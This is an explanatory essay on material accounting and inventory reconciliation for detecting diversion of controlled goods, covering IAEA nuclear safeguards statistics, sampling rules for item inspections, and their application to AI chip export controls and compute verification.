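# Material accounting and inventory reconciliation for detecting diversion of controlled goods

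## What are controlled goods, and how does accounting for them work?

Material accounting is a way to detect that something has gone missing. The holder of a stock records what comes in and what goes out, calculates how much should be left, and checks that figure against a count or measurement of what is there. Nuclear plants do this with plutonium, pharmacies with morphine and armies with rifles. These are all controlled goods, meaning goods whose possession, use or transfer the law restricts because of the harm they could do. The restrictions vary by good. Holding plutonium requires a licence, while an American company may buy any number of advanced AI chips and needs permission only to send them to certain countries or customers.

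Diversion means moving controlled goods from an authorised holder, place or use to an unauthorised one. People often leave "use" out of the definition, but it belongs there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments are not making bombs with the material, has used the term since 1961 without settling what it covers. Its 2001 glossary describes diversion as the undeclared removal of declared material from a facility under inspection. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that this is too narrow and that diversion is use for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the material left a facility or had been declared. Otherwise a government could escape the ban by declaring nothing. The model inspection agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show that the material went into a weapon.

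Carlson's reading seems better. It means that even a complete and honest count does not rule out diversion, because goods can be used for the wrong purpose while they are still where they should be.

### Owners, insiders and buyers

Which checks are any use depends on who is doing the diverting.

An owner, such as a government with its own plutonium plant, employs the guards, runs the cameras and keeps the books. Checks by the owner's staff therefore prove little, so someone from outside has to measure the material.

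An insider is an employee or contractor with authorised access. Guards routinely let insiders in, so the owner's accounts are the natural defence against insider theft, provided the thief does not also keep the accounts.

Sometimes a buyer gets the goods lawfully, with an invoice and perhaps a licence, and then resells them to someone who could not have bought them from the original seller. Better stocktaking by the seller would not catch this, because the sale is recorded and the warehouse count matches the books. Someone has to check the buyer's stock after the sale. This is called an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that the goods are where the buyer declared and are being used as declared.

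The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) uses a bank to illustrate the risks posed by owners and insiders. The vault keeps robbers out, the bank's own accounts and internal auditors catch dishonest staff, and external auditors check that management isn't stealing. IAEA inspectors correspond to the external auditors. The comparison leaves out the buyer, since a bank does not care what customers do with the cash they withdraw, and this is a serious omission for AI chips.

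### The balance equation

The arithmetic is short:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The first three terms together make the book inventory, the amount that should be present according to the records. The closing stock is the physical inventory, the amount found by counting or measuring on a given date. The IAEA calls the difference between them "material unaccounted for", or MUF. MUF is positive when staff find less than the recorded amount and negative when they find more.

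A hypothetical warehouse starts the quarter with 100 servers, receives 40 and ships 30, so its book inventory is 110. If the staff count 110, the difference is zero. The table starts with this case and then changes one thing at a time.

| What happened | Opening | Receipts booked | Removals booked | Counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and count are both right | 100 | 40 | 30 | 110 | 0 |
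| A clerk books 45 receipts, but only 40 arrived | 100 | 45 | 30 | 110 | +5 |
| Five servers leave and nobody records it | 100 | 40 | 30 | 105 | +5 |
| The counters overlook five servers | 100 | 40 | 30 | 105 | +5 |
| A thief takes five and books them as shipped | 100 | 40 | 35 | 105 | 0 |
| A thief takes five and reports a count of 110 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 110 | 0 |

A false receipt, an unrecorded removal and a miscount all produce the same difference of +5. The unrecorded removal may be a theft, or a shipment whose dispatch note someone forgot to file. The false receipt could also hide a theft, if a driver kept five servers and a clerk signed for them anyway. The IAEA therefore treats a difference as an estimate of how much might have been available for diversion, not as an indication in itself that diversion occurred.

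Later counts help a little in distinguishing a miscount from a theft. Each closing count becomes the next opening stock, so a miscount reverses itself once the goods are counted correctly. If the staff overlooked five servers in March and find them in June, the June difference is −5, which cancels the +5 from March. If the servers had been stolen, later counts would not cancel the March difference.

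The last two rows are more troubling, because five servers are missing but the difference is zero. The same thing can happen if 40 servers arrive and the clerk books only 35. The warehouse then holds five servers that appear on no record, and if someone takes them, the remaining stock matches the books. A surplus therefore deserves as much suspicion as a shortage. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*, a 2015 guide concerned mainly with insider theft, lists an unexpected item with no record among the irregularities that a plant should investigate.

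### Drawing the boundary and taking the count

The equation can only be applied to a place with defined boundaries, which nuclear accountants call a material balance area. Staff record what enters the area, what leaves it and what is in it. A material balance area can be a whole power station or a single laboratory.

If one accounting area covers the whole site, moving a box from one room to another doesn't change the area's total and needs no report, which saves a great deal of paperwork. But if five boxes are missing, they may have gone from anywhere on the site. Smaller areas narrow the search but require a record, and for powders and liquids a measurement, whenever material moves between them. For a plant that makes nuclear fuel, the IAEA suggests three areas: the store of incoming material, the production process, and the store of finished fuel. Leaving the two large stores out of the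 process area's balance makes a discrepancy there easier to see. Areas meant to catch insiders are often smaller still, and the IAEA prefers that one named person be responsible for the material in each.

Taking a physical inventory is more laborious than the word "count" suggests. In the IAEA's version the staff stop all movements first, so that no item turns up in two rooms or in neither. The people who count are not the people responsible for the goods, and nobody counts alone. For each item they check the identity number, the seal and the location, and they may put a coloured sticker on it so that no one counts it again. They make sure that containers marked "empty" are empty. Afterwards they compare their list with the books item by item, look into every discrepancy, and correct the books to match the count. (Outside inspectors rarely have time for all this and check a sample.)

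Checking each item is worthwhile because the total count can be correct even when the contents are wrong. For example, if a warehouse holds 109 boxed servers and one empty box, a count of the boxes still gives 110.

Once the staff have written off five missing servers, the next balance starts from the lower figure and closes at zero, so it doesn't show the earlier loss. Someone who takes a little every quarter leaves a series of small differences, none of them alarming by itself. This is why the IAEA also wants plants to look at the running total of these differences over several periods.

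### Shippers, receivers and independent records

Goods in transit are not included in anyone's inventory count, so the receiver compares what arrived with what the shipper claims to have sent. Under the IAEA's reporting rules, a nuclear plant first enters the shipper's figure for a delivery. If its own measurement differs, it reports the shipper-receiver difference as a separate entry, so both numbers stay on file. The receiver should also check the seals and identity numbers, and resolve any significant difference before the material goes into production, while it can still be measured again.

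Comparing the shipper's and receiver's figures is only as useful as the receiver's own measurement. Power reactors mostly accept the shipper's figures for the fuel they receive, so shipper-receiver differences do not normally arise there. This practice is sensible for sealed fuel assemblies and saves effort, but the lack of differences is not evidence that the shipper's figures were correct, because nobody checked them with a second measurement.

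Every reconciliation compares two records, or a record and a count, and requires someone to explain each difference. The comparison is a check only if no one person can write both. In the IAEA's example, one employee calibrates the scale and weighs the container, and another independently enters the result. The manager in charge of accounting should likewise be independent of the departments that handle the material. If a company's stock system fills in the "count" from its own dispatch data, the company has only one record.

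A dishonest buyer can easily get around the shipper-receiver comparison by truthfully confirming that all 30 servers arrived, then reselling them a month later.

### Bulk material and items

Unlike a banknote, which has its value printed on it, a drum of uranium oxide has contents that the IAEA points out can never be determined exactly. Staff can weigh the drum, take a sample and analyse it, but each step adds some error. Bulk material (powder, liquid or gas) also clings to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. A plant that processes it should therefore expect some difference between its records and its measured inventory every time, and needs statistics to judge whether that difference is larger than measurement error can explain.

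Item accounting covers separate, identifiable objects that people can count exactly, so the expected difference between the records and the physical count is zero. According to the IAEA, any other result indicates a serious problem: somebody has lost, stolen or misplaced an item, or the record-keeping is inadequate. Stored plutonium decays, but staff can calculate the decay and adjust for it.

Seals let a plant account for measured material as items. Once staff have measured a drum and put a good seal on it, they can check the seal and the number at the next inventory instead of measuring the drum again. The original measurement error remains, but it doesn't change between inventories, so it no longer distorts the balance.

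AI servers and chips are individual items with serial numbers, and in this respect they are much easier to account for than plutonium. But a server, like the drum, is a container. It holds several valuable chips, and a count of servers accounts for those chips only if there is reason to believe that nobody has opened the case.

### What accounting adds to guards, seals and cameras

Guards and locks can stop a theft, while accounting detects it afterwards and prevents theft only by deterring thieves who know that someone will notice. Its strength, according to the IAEA, is that it should reveal a loss no matter who took the goods or how, as long as nobody has tampered with the accounts. How much an owner should rely on each depends on how the goods are used. Good locks are nearly enough for a vault that nobody opens, but accounting matters more in a workshop where dozens of people handle the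 material every day, because locks do little there.

Seals and cameras fall somewhere in between. An intact seal is good evidence that the contents are intact, if the seal is hard to copy (the IAEA rules out lead and wax). A broken seal shows that somebody may have opened the container, but not whether any material is missing. A camera can show who was in the room, which accounting can seldom do. Accounting provides a quantity, an area and a period, such as five servers missing from one warehouse between the March and June counts. Investigators can then ask who had access. If staff count only once a year, a theft may go unnoticed for most of that year.

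### The route of an AI chip

Many companies handle an AI chip before anyone uses it. A designer such as Nvidia draws up the circuit, and a foundry, usually a separate company, makes it on silicon wafers. A packager cuts up the wafers, joins each processor to its memory and tests the result. A server maker mounts several finished chips in a machine, a distributor may sell the machine on, and a data centre installs it, often to rent out the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 45 countries, and to send them anywhere if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil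 to the list because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there; customers with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Foundries and packagers now also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS's rules count the designer as approved or authorised, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how BIS, in January 2026, stopped presuming that it would refuse exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began to review those exports case by case.

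Carlson's point about use also applies to the November rule. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply. The rule can also cover chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre may need new authorisation when the use of its computing capacity changes. A physical inventory would not detect such a change, because every chip would still be in its rack. The evidence of diversion would be in the customer records, and BIS now expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of how data centres check their customers.

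## How large a loss can measured inventories of nuclear material reveal?

A data centre that has lost no chips can count them and get exactly the number in its books. At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or a powder, the inventory difference between the books and the measured amount is almost never zero, even if no plutonium has been taken, because the measurement errors would have to cancel exactly. A plant that reported exactly zero every year would therefore look suspicious. Inspectors need to know how large a difference measurement error could plausibly produce, because a loss smaller than that could go undetected.

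The hardest case is a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The fuel arrives in assemblies whose plutonium content the reactor operator has calculated but nobody has measured. Staff chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid, and make the first measurement in a vessel called the accountancy tank, where they multiply the volume of liquid by the concentration of plutonium in a sample. The solution then runs through many pipes and tanks. Most of the plutonium comes out as purified product, which staff measure again. Some stays behind in sludge and in the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel, where it is much harder to measure.

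### How the errors combine

The usual yardstick is the standard deviation of the inventory difference, or sigma. If nothing is missing, about two-thirds of a plant's inventory differences should fall within one sigma of zero and about 95% within two.

To calculate sigma when the errors are independent, analysts estimate the error in each term of the balance equation, square the errors, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose the errors are 3 kg for the opening stock, 60 kg for receipts, 50 kg for removals and 3 kg for the closing stock:

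sigma = √(3² + 60² + 50² + 3²) ≈ 78 kg

The result is less than the plain sum of 116 kg because independent errors partly offset one another. It depends almost entirely on the two large errors, so measuring both stocks perfectly would still leave sigma at 78 kg.

The total error on a year's receipts depends heavily on whether the measurement errors are random or systematic. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next, some high and some low, so they partly cancel. Systematic error, or bias, is the same every time, as with a scale that always reads heavy. Suppose a plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kg. A random error of 1% is 0.2 kg per batch, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches, to 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. If the instrument instead reads 1% high on every batch, the total is wrong by 80 kg, and repeating the measurements with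 it does not reduce the error.

The main way to reduce sigma is to look for biases by measuring reference samples of known content. Staff can then correct for the bias they find, but some always remains. A bias can also cancel if it affects receipts and removals equally, but a reprocessing plant can't rely on this because it measures a dirty, highly radioactive solution at one end and a purified product at the other.

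The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the expected uncertainty in a material balance for different kinds of plant: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for separate waste stores. For a waste store containing 32 kg of plutonium, the standard deviation is therefore 8 kg, which the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

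### Where to set the alarm

Inspectors must choose a threshold above which a difference triggers an alarm. The derivation below assumes that errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve and that sigma is known.

When no material is missing, the differences scatter around zero, and 5% of them lie more than 1.645 sigma above it. A threshold at 1.645 sigma therefore gives a false alarm in one of every 20 such balances.

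Now suppose that a quantity L is missing. The whole curve moves up by L. If L happens to equal the threshold, the measured difference is as likely to fall below it as above it, and the inspectors have only a 50% chance of an alarm. To get an alarm 95% of the time, L has to be a further 1.645 sigma above the threshold:

L = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma

This is usually called the "smallest detectable loss," but the name is a little misleading because smaller losses sometimes set off the alarm too. A loss of two sigma does so 64% of the time, and a loss of one sigma 26% of the time.

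The two percentages come from an advisory group to the IAEA. According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), the group's guidelines recommend at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with a false alarm rate below 5%. The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false alarm rate. This stricter rate raises the threshold to 2.33 sigma and the detectable loss to almost 4 sigma.

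### An 800-tonne plant

Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1% plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes a year handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, sigma is 80 kg, the threshold is 132 kg and the detectable loss is 263 kg. That loss is about 33 times the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, which is 8 kg. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded.

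Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this calculation in 1990 for the plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports Miller's result as 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. The gap between 246 and 263 kg disappears if the fuel contains slightly less than 1% plutonium. James Lovett, a former IAEA official writing in *Physics and Society* (1990), gave 250 kg as the IAEA's own accounting goal for a plant of this size, so the agency and its critics agreed on the arithmetic.

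A loss of 8 kg, enough for one bomb, is a tenth of a standard deviation and raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%.

If 246 kg of material is missing, there is a 95% chance of an alarm. That differs from the chance that material is missing if there is an alarm, so Lyman isn't quite right to describe 246 kg as the amount that a diversion must exceed before anyone could be 95% certain that it had happened. Suppose that one year in 1,000 at such plants involves a diversion of this size. Over 1,000 years, inspectors would get about one true alarm and 50 false ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it is very weak evidence of diversion.

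Lyman argued that inspectors should accept more false alarms, since travellers did so at airports after the attacks of September 2001. But even a false alarm rate of 20% would only reduce the detectable loss from 263 kg to about 200 kg. Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, later pointed out that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

### Have measurements improved?

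Miller's conclusion depends on the 1% uncertainty. In 2005 Lyman called the IAEA's continued use of that figure perhaps the best indication of how little progress there had been. Kuperman and colleagues made the same argument in 2014, and the 2022 glossary still lists 1%.

The argument is weak because unrevised figures are not evidence for or against progress. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) explains that the agency set these figures in the 1970s, that they reflect what plants could achieve then, and that nobody has revised them since.

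For individual measurements, the IAEA now relies on target values for random and systematic error, set separately for each method and material. It derives them from more than 30 years of paired results from plant operators and inspectors. The targets are not legal requirements, but a typical plant laboratory should be able to meet them under normal conditions. An article in Nuclear Engineering International, apparently from the late 1990s, gave typical uncertainties of 0.1 to 1% for chemical and physical analysis of samples, and 1 to 10% for instruments that measure radiation from outside a container.

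A whole balance is less certain than the analysis of one sample because errors in volume and sampling, and the plutonium in waste, add to the uncertainty. Lovett reviewed estimates of the uncertainty for entire balances at reprocessing plants. Specialists had suggested 0.2% or 0.4%, and he chose 0.3% as a reasonable guess. The table shows how much such an improvement would achieve at the 800-tonne plant, with one balance a year and a 5% false alarm rate.

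| Uncertainty of the balance | Sigma | Loss detected 95% of the time | In significant quantities | Chance that a loss of 8 kg raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 | 6% |
| 0.3% | 24 kg | 79 kg | 10 | 9% |
| 0.2% | 16 kg | 53 kg | 7 | 13% |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 1 | 95% |

Miller's figure may well be three or more times too high for a good modern plant, but the conclusion still holds. An annual balance would need an uncertainty of 0.03% to reveal the loss of one significant quantity, and even the best analyses of single samples in the ranges above have three times that uncertainty.

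Waste is a particular obstacle. Miller hoped for better instruments to measure it, and Lyman found that laboratories had developed some. These worked well on pure, well-characterised plutonium, but waste is usually a contaminated mixture containing little plutonium.

### What the IAEA aims to detect

The IAEA's goal for a plant has a quantity component and a timeliness component. For quantity, inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity or more between one physical inventory and the next. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb. For timeliness, inspectors should do enough checks during the year to rule out the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

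How soon inspectors should notice a loss depends on how quickly a government could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the detection goals from the agency's 2001 glossary: one month for separated plutonium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium. The agency may allow longer where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities.

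Cochran finds it puzzling that the detection-time goal for separated plutonium is longer than the time needed to make the weapon parts. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomats to respond to an alarm. He would like the significant quantities to be about eight times smaller, because a skilled designer needs much less than 8 kg of plutonium. The 800-tonne plant would then look far worse, since 263 kg would be more than 250 significant quantities.

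These numbers are guidelines rather than requirements. According to Cochran, the advisory group proposed them provisionally in 1977 for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. For large plants the agency then adopted a looser standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements could detect. Lovett's 250 kg came from this goal. Lovett says the agency decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten the goal as measurements improved, because that would penalise operators for measuring well. By 1991 the agency's revised inspection criteria no longer used the term. Lyman suspects that dropping it helped to conceal how poor conventional accounting was, although he acknowledges that others saw the change as a tightening. The IAEA now plans inspections country by country, and can set a target such as a required probability of detecting the loss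 of one significant quantity within a given time.

Lovett explains why the size of sigma matters. Inspectors in 1990 were searching for records falsified at the level of 8 kg, but if the unfalsified balance is uncertain by far more than that, a diverter doesn't need to falsify anything.

### Taking a little at a time

The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) when a diverter removes material, leaves the records truthful, and hopes the resulting difference will pass for measurement error. An operator can make that difference look smaller by overstating the plutonium in waste, unless inspectors check the waste. A large, sudden removal would stand out more, so a patient diverter spreads the removals over many months or years.

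A running total of the differences helps against this, but slowly. Suppose sigma is 24 kg a year and someone takes 24 kg every year. After n years the loss is 24n kg, but if the errors are independent from year to year, the sigma of the running total is only 24√n kg. The loss reaches 3.29 sigma after 11 years, by which time about 260 kg of plutonium is gone. Independence is an optimistic assumption. If the same bias persists every year, it accumulates as fast as the theft, and extra years of data don't help.

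Sequential tests use the order of the differences as well as their total. Lovett reports that specialists favoured Page's test, which works roughly as follows. After each balance, the analyst expresses the difference in units of sigma, subtracts a small allowance, say 0.5, and adds the result to a running score, resetting the score to zero whenever it turns negative. The test raises an alarm when the score passes some limit, say 4. If no material is being diverted, the allowance keeps bringing the score back down. If one sigma goes missing every period, the score rises by 0.5 a period on average and passes the limit after about nine periods, even though no single difference looked alarming.

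With annual balances, nine periods would take nine years. Sequential tests therefore need more frequent balances, which near-real-time accounting is meant to provide.

### Near-real-time accounting

In this system the operator keeps detailed, current records of the plutonium in each container and piece of equipment, including the uncertainty of each measurement, and makes them available to the IAEA. The operator can then close a balance about once a week without waiting for the annual inventory.

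Weekly inventories would make smaller losses detectable at the 800-tonne plant. If the plant runs for 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg of plutonium a week, and 1% of that is 1.6 kg. Multiplying by 3.29 gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg, which is below the significant quantity of 8 kg. Miller also found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

According to Lyman, a proper physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment, so a plant that took one every week would have no time to operate. To account for its plutonium that often, the plant has to estimate the amount in its tanks and pipes while the process is running. Lovett thought this feasible because most of the plutonium sits in buffer tanks between stages, where staff can measure volume and concentration.

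But the error in those estimates now counts twice, at the start of the week and at the end. Suppose the tanks hold 200 kg and staff can measure this to within 1%, or 2 kg. Sigma for the week rises from 1.6 kg to √(1.6² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.2 kg, and the detectable loss rises to nearly 11 kg. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Fifty tests a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce two or three. Keeping the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5% requires raising the threshold to about 3.1 sigma, which increases the detectable loss to about 15 kg.

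This rough figure is close to a published one. Lovett cites Gupta and Bicking's estimate that near-real-time accounting with a 1% uncertainty could detect a loss of 18 kg over one week or 24 kg over a year. The yearly figure is far below the 263 kg for a single annual balance. Lovett explains that sequential tests compare each balance with the plant's past experience to detect a change in the trend. A steady bias is already part of that experience, so it does not appear as a change.

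A steady theft could also become part of the background. If a government starts diverting plutonium on the plant's first day and never varies the amount, the diversion won't change the trend. The method should work much better against an operator or insider who starts taking material later, such as in the plant's fifth year.

Lovett thought near-real-time accounting with a 0.3% uncertainty should reach the 8 kg goal, though he admitted the extrapolation was not strictly correct. Lyman was more doubtful, citing the British plant Thorp, whose operator had described its near-real-time system as fully operational but took about eight months to notice dissolved fuel leaking from a pipe.

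### How far do cameras and design checks answer Miller?

Safeguards practitioners reasonably object that the IAEA doesn't rely on accounts alone. Its inspectors compare the plant with its design drawings to look for undeclared pipes, put seals on tanks and cameras over transfer routes, and install radiation detectors at openings through which plutonium might leave. Sensors also monitor the process. A diverter has to get past all of these, so Miller's calculation cannot give the chance that the whole system would miss a diversion.

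This reply is correct, and it is strong for sudden removals. If a solution contains 200 grams of plutonium per litre, 40 litres of it contain 8 kg. A level sensor might register the loss of 40 litres from a tank within minutes, while the annual balance would almost certainly not reveal it.

It is less convincing for small, repeated removals from the middle of the process. Kuperman and colleagues argue that a reprocessing plant has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that cameras and seals cannot cover large parts of it. They regard surveillance as useful but no substitute for better accounting. The IAEA's position is not so different. A policy document from the IAEA (2014) puts accounting, and checking the accounts in the field, at the core of safeguards. Surveillance mostly preserves the value of earlier measurements. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors may have to measure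 the material again, and they are then back to the same sigma. (Where measuring is difficult, the IAEA normally uses two surveillance or sealing measures together, partly to reduce the need for this.)

Rokkasho is the best test of the combined approach, because a large multinational effort designed its safeguards from the early 1990s onwards. In 2005 Lyman found no report claiming that the system would meet the IAEA's detection goals. The team that developed the system named open and full cooperation between the agency, the government and the operator as the most important factor in its success. A government that was diverting plutonium would be very unlikely to cooperate in that way. The IAEA also shares the plant's on-site laboratory with the operator, whose measurements it is supposed to check, so it has to guard against tampering there too.

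A broader version of the reply is that stolen plutonium would still need further processing outside the plant, so the IAEA can relax some of its checks at a country's declared facilities if it is confident that the country has no secret ones. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires the agency to find every secret facility in the country, and that the processing could take place in another country.

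Miller's argument therefore holds for the accounts, and the other measures only partly overcome the problem. They make a quick removal of 8 kg much riskier than it would appear from the annual balance alone. But inspectors still depend mainly on measurements to detect an owner who takes a few hundred grams a week from a part of the plant that no camera covers.

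## How many items must an inspector check, and what can a count miss?

The IAEA runs statistical tests of inventory differences only at plants that handle bulk material, because the expected difference for countable items is zero. If the records list 10,000 servers and the warehouse holds 9,999, that difference is a finding, even if it turns out to be a typing error.

If an unrecorded machine replaces the missing server, the total is still 10,000, but comparing serial numbers shows that a server listed in the books is missing and that the machine in its place isn't listed.

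The reliability of checking items by number depends on the link between the number and the object. A serial number that the maker engraves or burns into an item is hard to separate from it, but a tag added later can come off. A seal links a number to the contents of a container. The IAEA's simpler seals have unique markings in the body as well as a number, so a copy with the right number should still look wrong. Its electronic seals monitor a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and log every opening and closing. Inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal fastens it, because an intact seal proves little if the lid can come off without disturbing it.

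### The sampling rule

Outside inspectors usually check only a sample because their time is short, and Avenhaus and Canty point out that the inspectors' agreement may limit that time further. Inspectors need to know how large a random sample must be for a good chance of finding at least one missing item.

Suppose the list contains N items, of which d are missing. The inspector picks n numbers at random and asks to see those items. The chance that a particular missing item is not among them is 1 − n/N. For the loss to go unnoticed, this has to happen for all d missing items:

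chance of missing the loss ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

If b is the largest chance of missing the loss that the inspector will accept, setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d))

With 10,000 items, 100 of them missing and b = 5%, n is about 295.

The IAEA uses this formula and rounds the answer up. The formula is approximate because it treats each missing item's chance of falling outside the sample as independent of the others. In fact, each missing item that falls outside the sample makes the next slightly less likely to do so, so the formula gives a sample a few items larger than necessary. Krieger and Burr compare it with the exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. In this example, the exact calculation gives 294.

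The table shows how many of the 10,000 items an inspector must check to have a given chance of finding at least one missing item. The IAEA commonly uses 20%, 50% and 90% as its low, medium and high detection probabilities.

| Items missing | 20% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 221 | 670 | 2,057 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 23 | 70 | 228 | 296 |
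| 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

Sampling works well for detecting large losses but is impractical for finding a single missing item. In an inventory of 10,000 servers, an inspector must check 9,500 to have a 95% chance of discovering that one is missing. Finding nothing missing in a smaller sample therefore doesn't show that everything is present. If ten servers are missing, an inspector who checks 295 has only a 26% chance of noticing.

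To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item, an inspector must check about three divided by the share that is missing, choosing items at random. If 1% is missing, about 300 checks are enough whether the stock is 10,000 items or a million. But if only 100 items are missing from a million, the inspector needs about 29,500 checks.

Someone therefore has to decide how large a loss matters. For nuclear material, the IAEA divides the amount it wants to detect by the average amount in each item. If a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, four cans make up the significant quantity of 8 kg. Inspectors must check 219 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one of four missing cans, and 28 for a 20% chance. If the cans stay missing and inspectors draw a new sample at each visit, a 20% chance per visit adds up to 67% over five visits. AI chips have no agreed equivalent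 of the significant quantity, and the formula can't be applied to them until someone picks one.

### Rooms and part-empty boxes

The formula requires the inspector to choose individual items at random from the whole list, which is inconvenient when they are spread over many buildings. Suppose the 10,000 servers are in 100 rooms and all 100 missing servers came from one room. An inspector who saves time by checking every server in three randomly chosen rooms will check about 300, the number the formula requires, but has only a 3% chance of picking the room with the missing servers.

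A thief can also take part of an item. The IAEA distinguishes between gross defects, where all or most of the declared material is missing, partial defects, and very small defects that only an accurate measurement would reveal. A server with some of its chips missing has a partial defect.

Suppose each server holds eight chips and the inspector wants a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 800 chips. If someone took 100 whole servers, 296 quick checks are enough. If someone took one chip from each of 800 servers, quick checks would find nothing, but so many servers are missing a chip that opening 38 is enough. The inspector can cover both cases by quickly checking 296 servers and opening 38 of them. Mixing the two kinds of theft doesn't help the thief much, since taking 50 whole servers and one chip from each of 400 others still carries about a 95% chance of detection. Sanborn's *Multi-Level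 Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* shows that inspectors can combine any number of checks, each with its own accuracy and effort, and still guarantee a chosen chance of detection.

### How many AI chips?

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI chips. The aim was to detect the training of a large AI model in breach of some future rule, rather than to find missing chips. At random moments, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. One chip with an incriminating fingerprint would be enough to expose the whole training run.

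Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Each chip would save a fingerprint every ten days on average. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

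The sampling rule gives nearly the same answer. Such a run, spread over a year, would occupy only about 105 of the 10 million chips. With N = 10 million, d = 105 and b = 10%, the rule gives about 217,000 checks. The number rises to about 228,000 after allowing for the roughly 5% of the chips involved that would have saved no fingerprint in a 30-day period.

Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help a developer avoid detection. Each chip would be less likely to be part of the training run, but inspectors would have more rounds to find one that was, and Shavit calculates that the chance of detection would fall by less than 5%. The size of the run matters far more. With 10 million ordinary H100s, inspectors would need 2.43 million samples a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, but only about 6,000 for a run 400 times larger.

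The staffing estimate depends entirely on the figure of 1,000 chips per inspector, which is a guess. Still, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) also roughly estimates that inspecting chips would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less.

Inspectors looking only for missing chips would have an easier job. If 1,000 of the 10 million were missing, 23,000 checks would give a 90% chance of finding that at least one was gone. At Shavit's rate, 23 people could do that many checks in a year. Doing enough checks seems less difficult than getting a complete list of chips and making sure that each check would expose a chip that is not what it appears to be.

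### When a check cannot recognise a fake

The calculations so far assume that an inspector who asks for a missing item will notice that it is missing. That is reasonable if the shelf is empty, but the owner may have put something else there. Detection requires both selecting a defective item and recognising it as defective, so the IAEA separates the chances of each.

Suppose a fake stands in for each of the 100 missing servers, and each check has a probability q of recognising a fake. The chance of missing the loss becomes:

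(1 − qn/N)^d

If q is 100%, the inspector still needs about 295 checks for a 95% chance of detection. The number doubles to 590 if q is 50%, and rises to about 2,950 if q is 10%. If q is 0%, the chance of detection is zero even if the inspector checks all 10,000 servers.

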